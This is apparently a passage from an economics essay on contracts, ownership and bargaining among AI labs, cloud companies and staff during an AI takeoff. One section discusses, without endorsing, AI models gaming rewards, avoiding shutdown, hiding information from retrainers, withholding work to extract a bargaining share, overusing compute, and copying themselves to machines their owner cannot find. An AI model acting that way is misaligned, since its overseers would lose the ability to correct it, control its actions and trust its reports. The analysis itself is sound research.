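A takeoff could make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose there is also an even chance each year that the partners will stop needing each other. Future cooperation is then worth only about $1.7 billion, so a much smaller temptation is enough to end it. The temptation would probably be growing too. If the partners expected to need each other for decades, a takeoff could instead make promises safer, because they would have more to lose. But in the example, a cloud company with its own copy no longer needs the lab very much.

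Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's main point is that ownership affects the temptation to break a promise. A supplier that owns a machine can threaten to sell the output to somebody else. If the customer owns the machine, it can take the output and refuse to pay a promised bonus. So who should own the machine depends partly on whose promise is harder to keep. A lab that gives a partner a copy of its weights should ask what the partner could then gain by breaking a promise, as well as whether the partner has been reliable so far.

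In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the leading lab may already be close to meeting that condition. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But the pledge lets OpenAI decide that it is itself in the lead, or that its rival is not safety-conscious enough. It also names no other company that could sue to enforce it, and an agreement between competitors to stop competing could raise antitrust problems.

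OpenAI would have the most to lose from keeping the pledge when the pledge mattered most. Suppose it had a 40 percent chance of winning a prize of 1,000 by competing, and would receive 100 for assisting the leader. Competing would be worth 400 on average, so keeping the pledge would mean giving up 300. A reputation for honesty usually helps a company in later deals, but a company that believed the race was nearly over would not expect many. OpenAI might keep the pledge anyway, because its foundation has a mission besides profit and can replace the directors, but its investors and most of its staff would have strong reasons to object.

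Labs would face the same temptation under Pachocki's proposal for pacing AI development. Kaplan describes the proposal as a set of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that each lab would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A lab that secretly crossed a limit might gain a lead that no later punishment could take away. The promises would be more believable if outsiders measured the models during training, so that other labs learned of a violation while they could still respond.

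### A model that does not obey its owner

In the property rights theory, an owner with the right to decide about a coal mine or a printing press can carry out the decision without resistance from the asset. When an AI model acts for hours or days without supervision, the owner may have the legal right to decide while the model's actions determine much of what happens.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a model's training goal to an incomplete contract. Designers can't describe everything they care about, for much the same reasons that lawyers can't. In one example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets that earned points, without finishing the race.

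A human contractor usually fills the gaps in her instructions sensibly. If somebody hires her to carry boxes across a room and a vase stands in the way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows what the law and other people expect, and she could lose money or her reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Today's models know far more about human expectations than that robot, but they may not act on what they know. A model told to speed up research might use chips the lab had promised to customers, breaking the lab's contract without anyone there deciding to.

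Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss systems that might act strategically to protect their goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or hiding information from people who could retrain them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner would still have formal authority over such a system, but the system would have real authority whenever it had more information than its supervisors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare retraining it to renegotiating a contract, in which one side may have to buy the other out. The terms of the first contract affect the price of the buyout, so they suggest designing a system's first goals with later changes in mind. They admit that this part is speculative.

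The three-party example can include such a model. Suppose it can withhold its work, and the weights are useless to the lab unless it cooperates. After automation, if nobody else has a copy, the lab's share falls from 463 to about 307, and the model could demand the same amount. The cloud company's share falls from 493 to 343, while the staff still get 43. This assumes that the model wants something and can bargain for it, which may never be true. But it shows that owning the weights is worth much less if the owner can't rely on the model.

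Replacing staff with models also removes people who might refuse an order. Researchers disagree with one another and some resign, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake or obey the same harmful instruction. Lifland and colleagues do not think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably follow its developers' intentions. If they are right, a lab could win every bargain over compute and staff and still not control the AI it builds.

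Ownership becomes less clear if a model copies itself to machines its owner can't find. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan 2026) covers AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner. If the system runs on a server that only one person or company uses, Fagan would give it to that user. If it runs on a large cloud service, he would generally give it to whoever first gets decrypted access and takes custody of it, and the government would offer a bounty if nobody thought this was worth the effort. These rules would give people, including the cloud companies that host stray systems, a reason to capture them. But they assume that somebody can capture the system, and legal title would not help an owner who couldn't.

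### If the takeoff is slow

Microsoft and OpenAI had time to revise their 2019 terms three times, and each version lasted long enough to be useful. If research had moved ten times faster, the six months between the last two revisions would have contained five years of progress at the actual pace.

In a slower takeoff, labs would have time to find other suppliers, and cloud companies would have time to build data centers. Courts could decide what an old licence means for a new kind of model before most of its value was gone.

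Staff would benefit from a slow takeoff too, because their bargaining power would fade gradually. Suppose that halfway through automation all three parties can make 300 together. The lab and the cloud company can make 200 without the staff, the cloud company and the staff can make 70 without the weights, and the lab and the staff can make 25 on other chips. The staff then get about 49, more than the 35 they got before automation or the 43 they get afterwards. In a slow takeoff they could use this period to bargain for equity or for a say in how the lab uses its models, but in a fast one it might end before they noticed.

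The parties would still need a measurable trigger to write into their new contracts. The title of a METR report from November describes the difficulty: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Loss is easier to measure than AGI, because anyone with access to a model can calculate it on an agreed set of text. A lab and a cloud company could agree to reopen the rent whenever an auditor found that loss had fallen below a certain level. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore make a model much better at research without triggering the clause.
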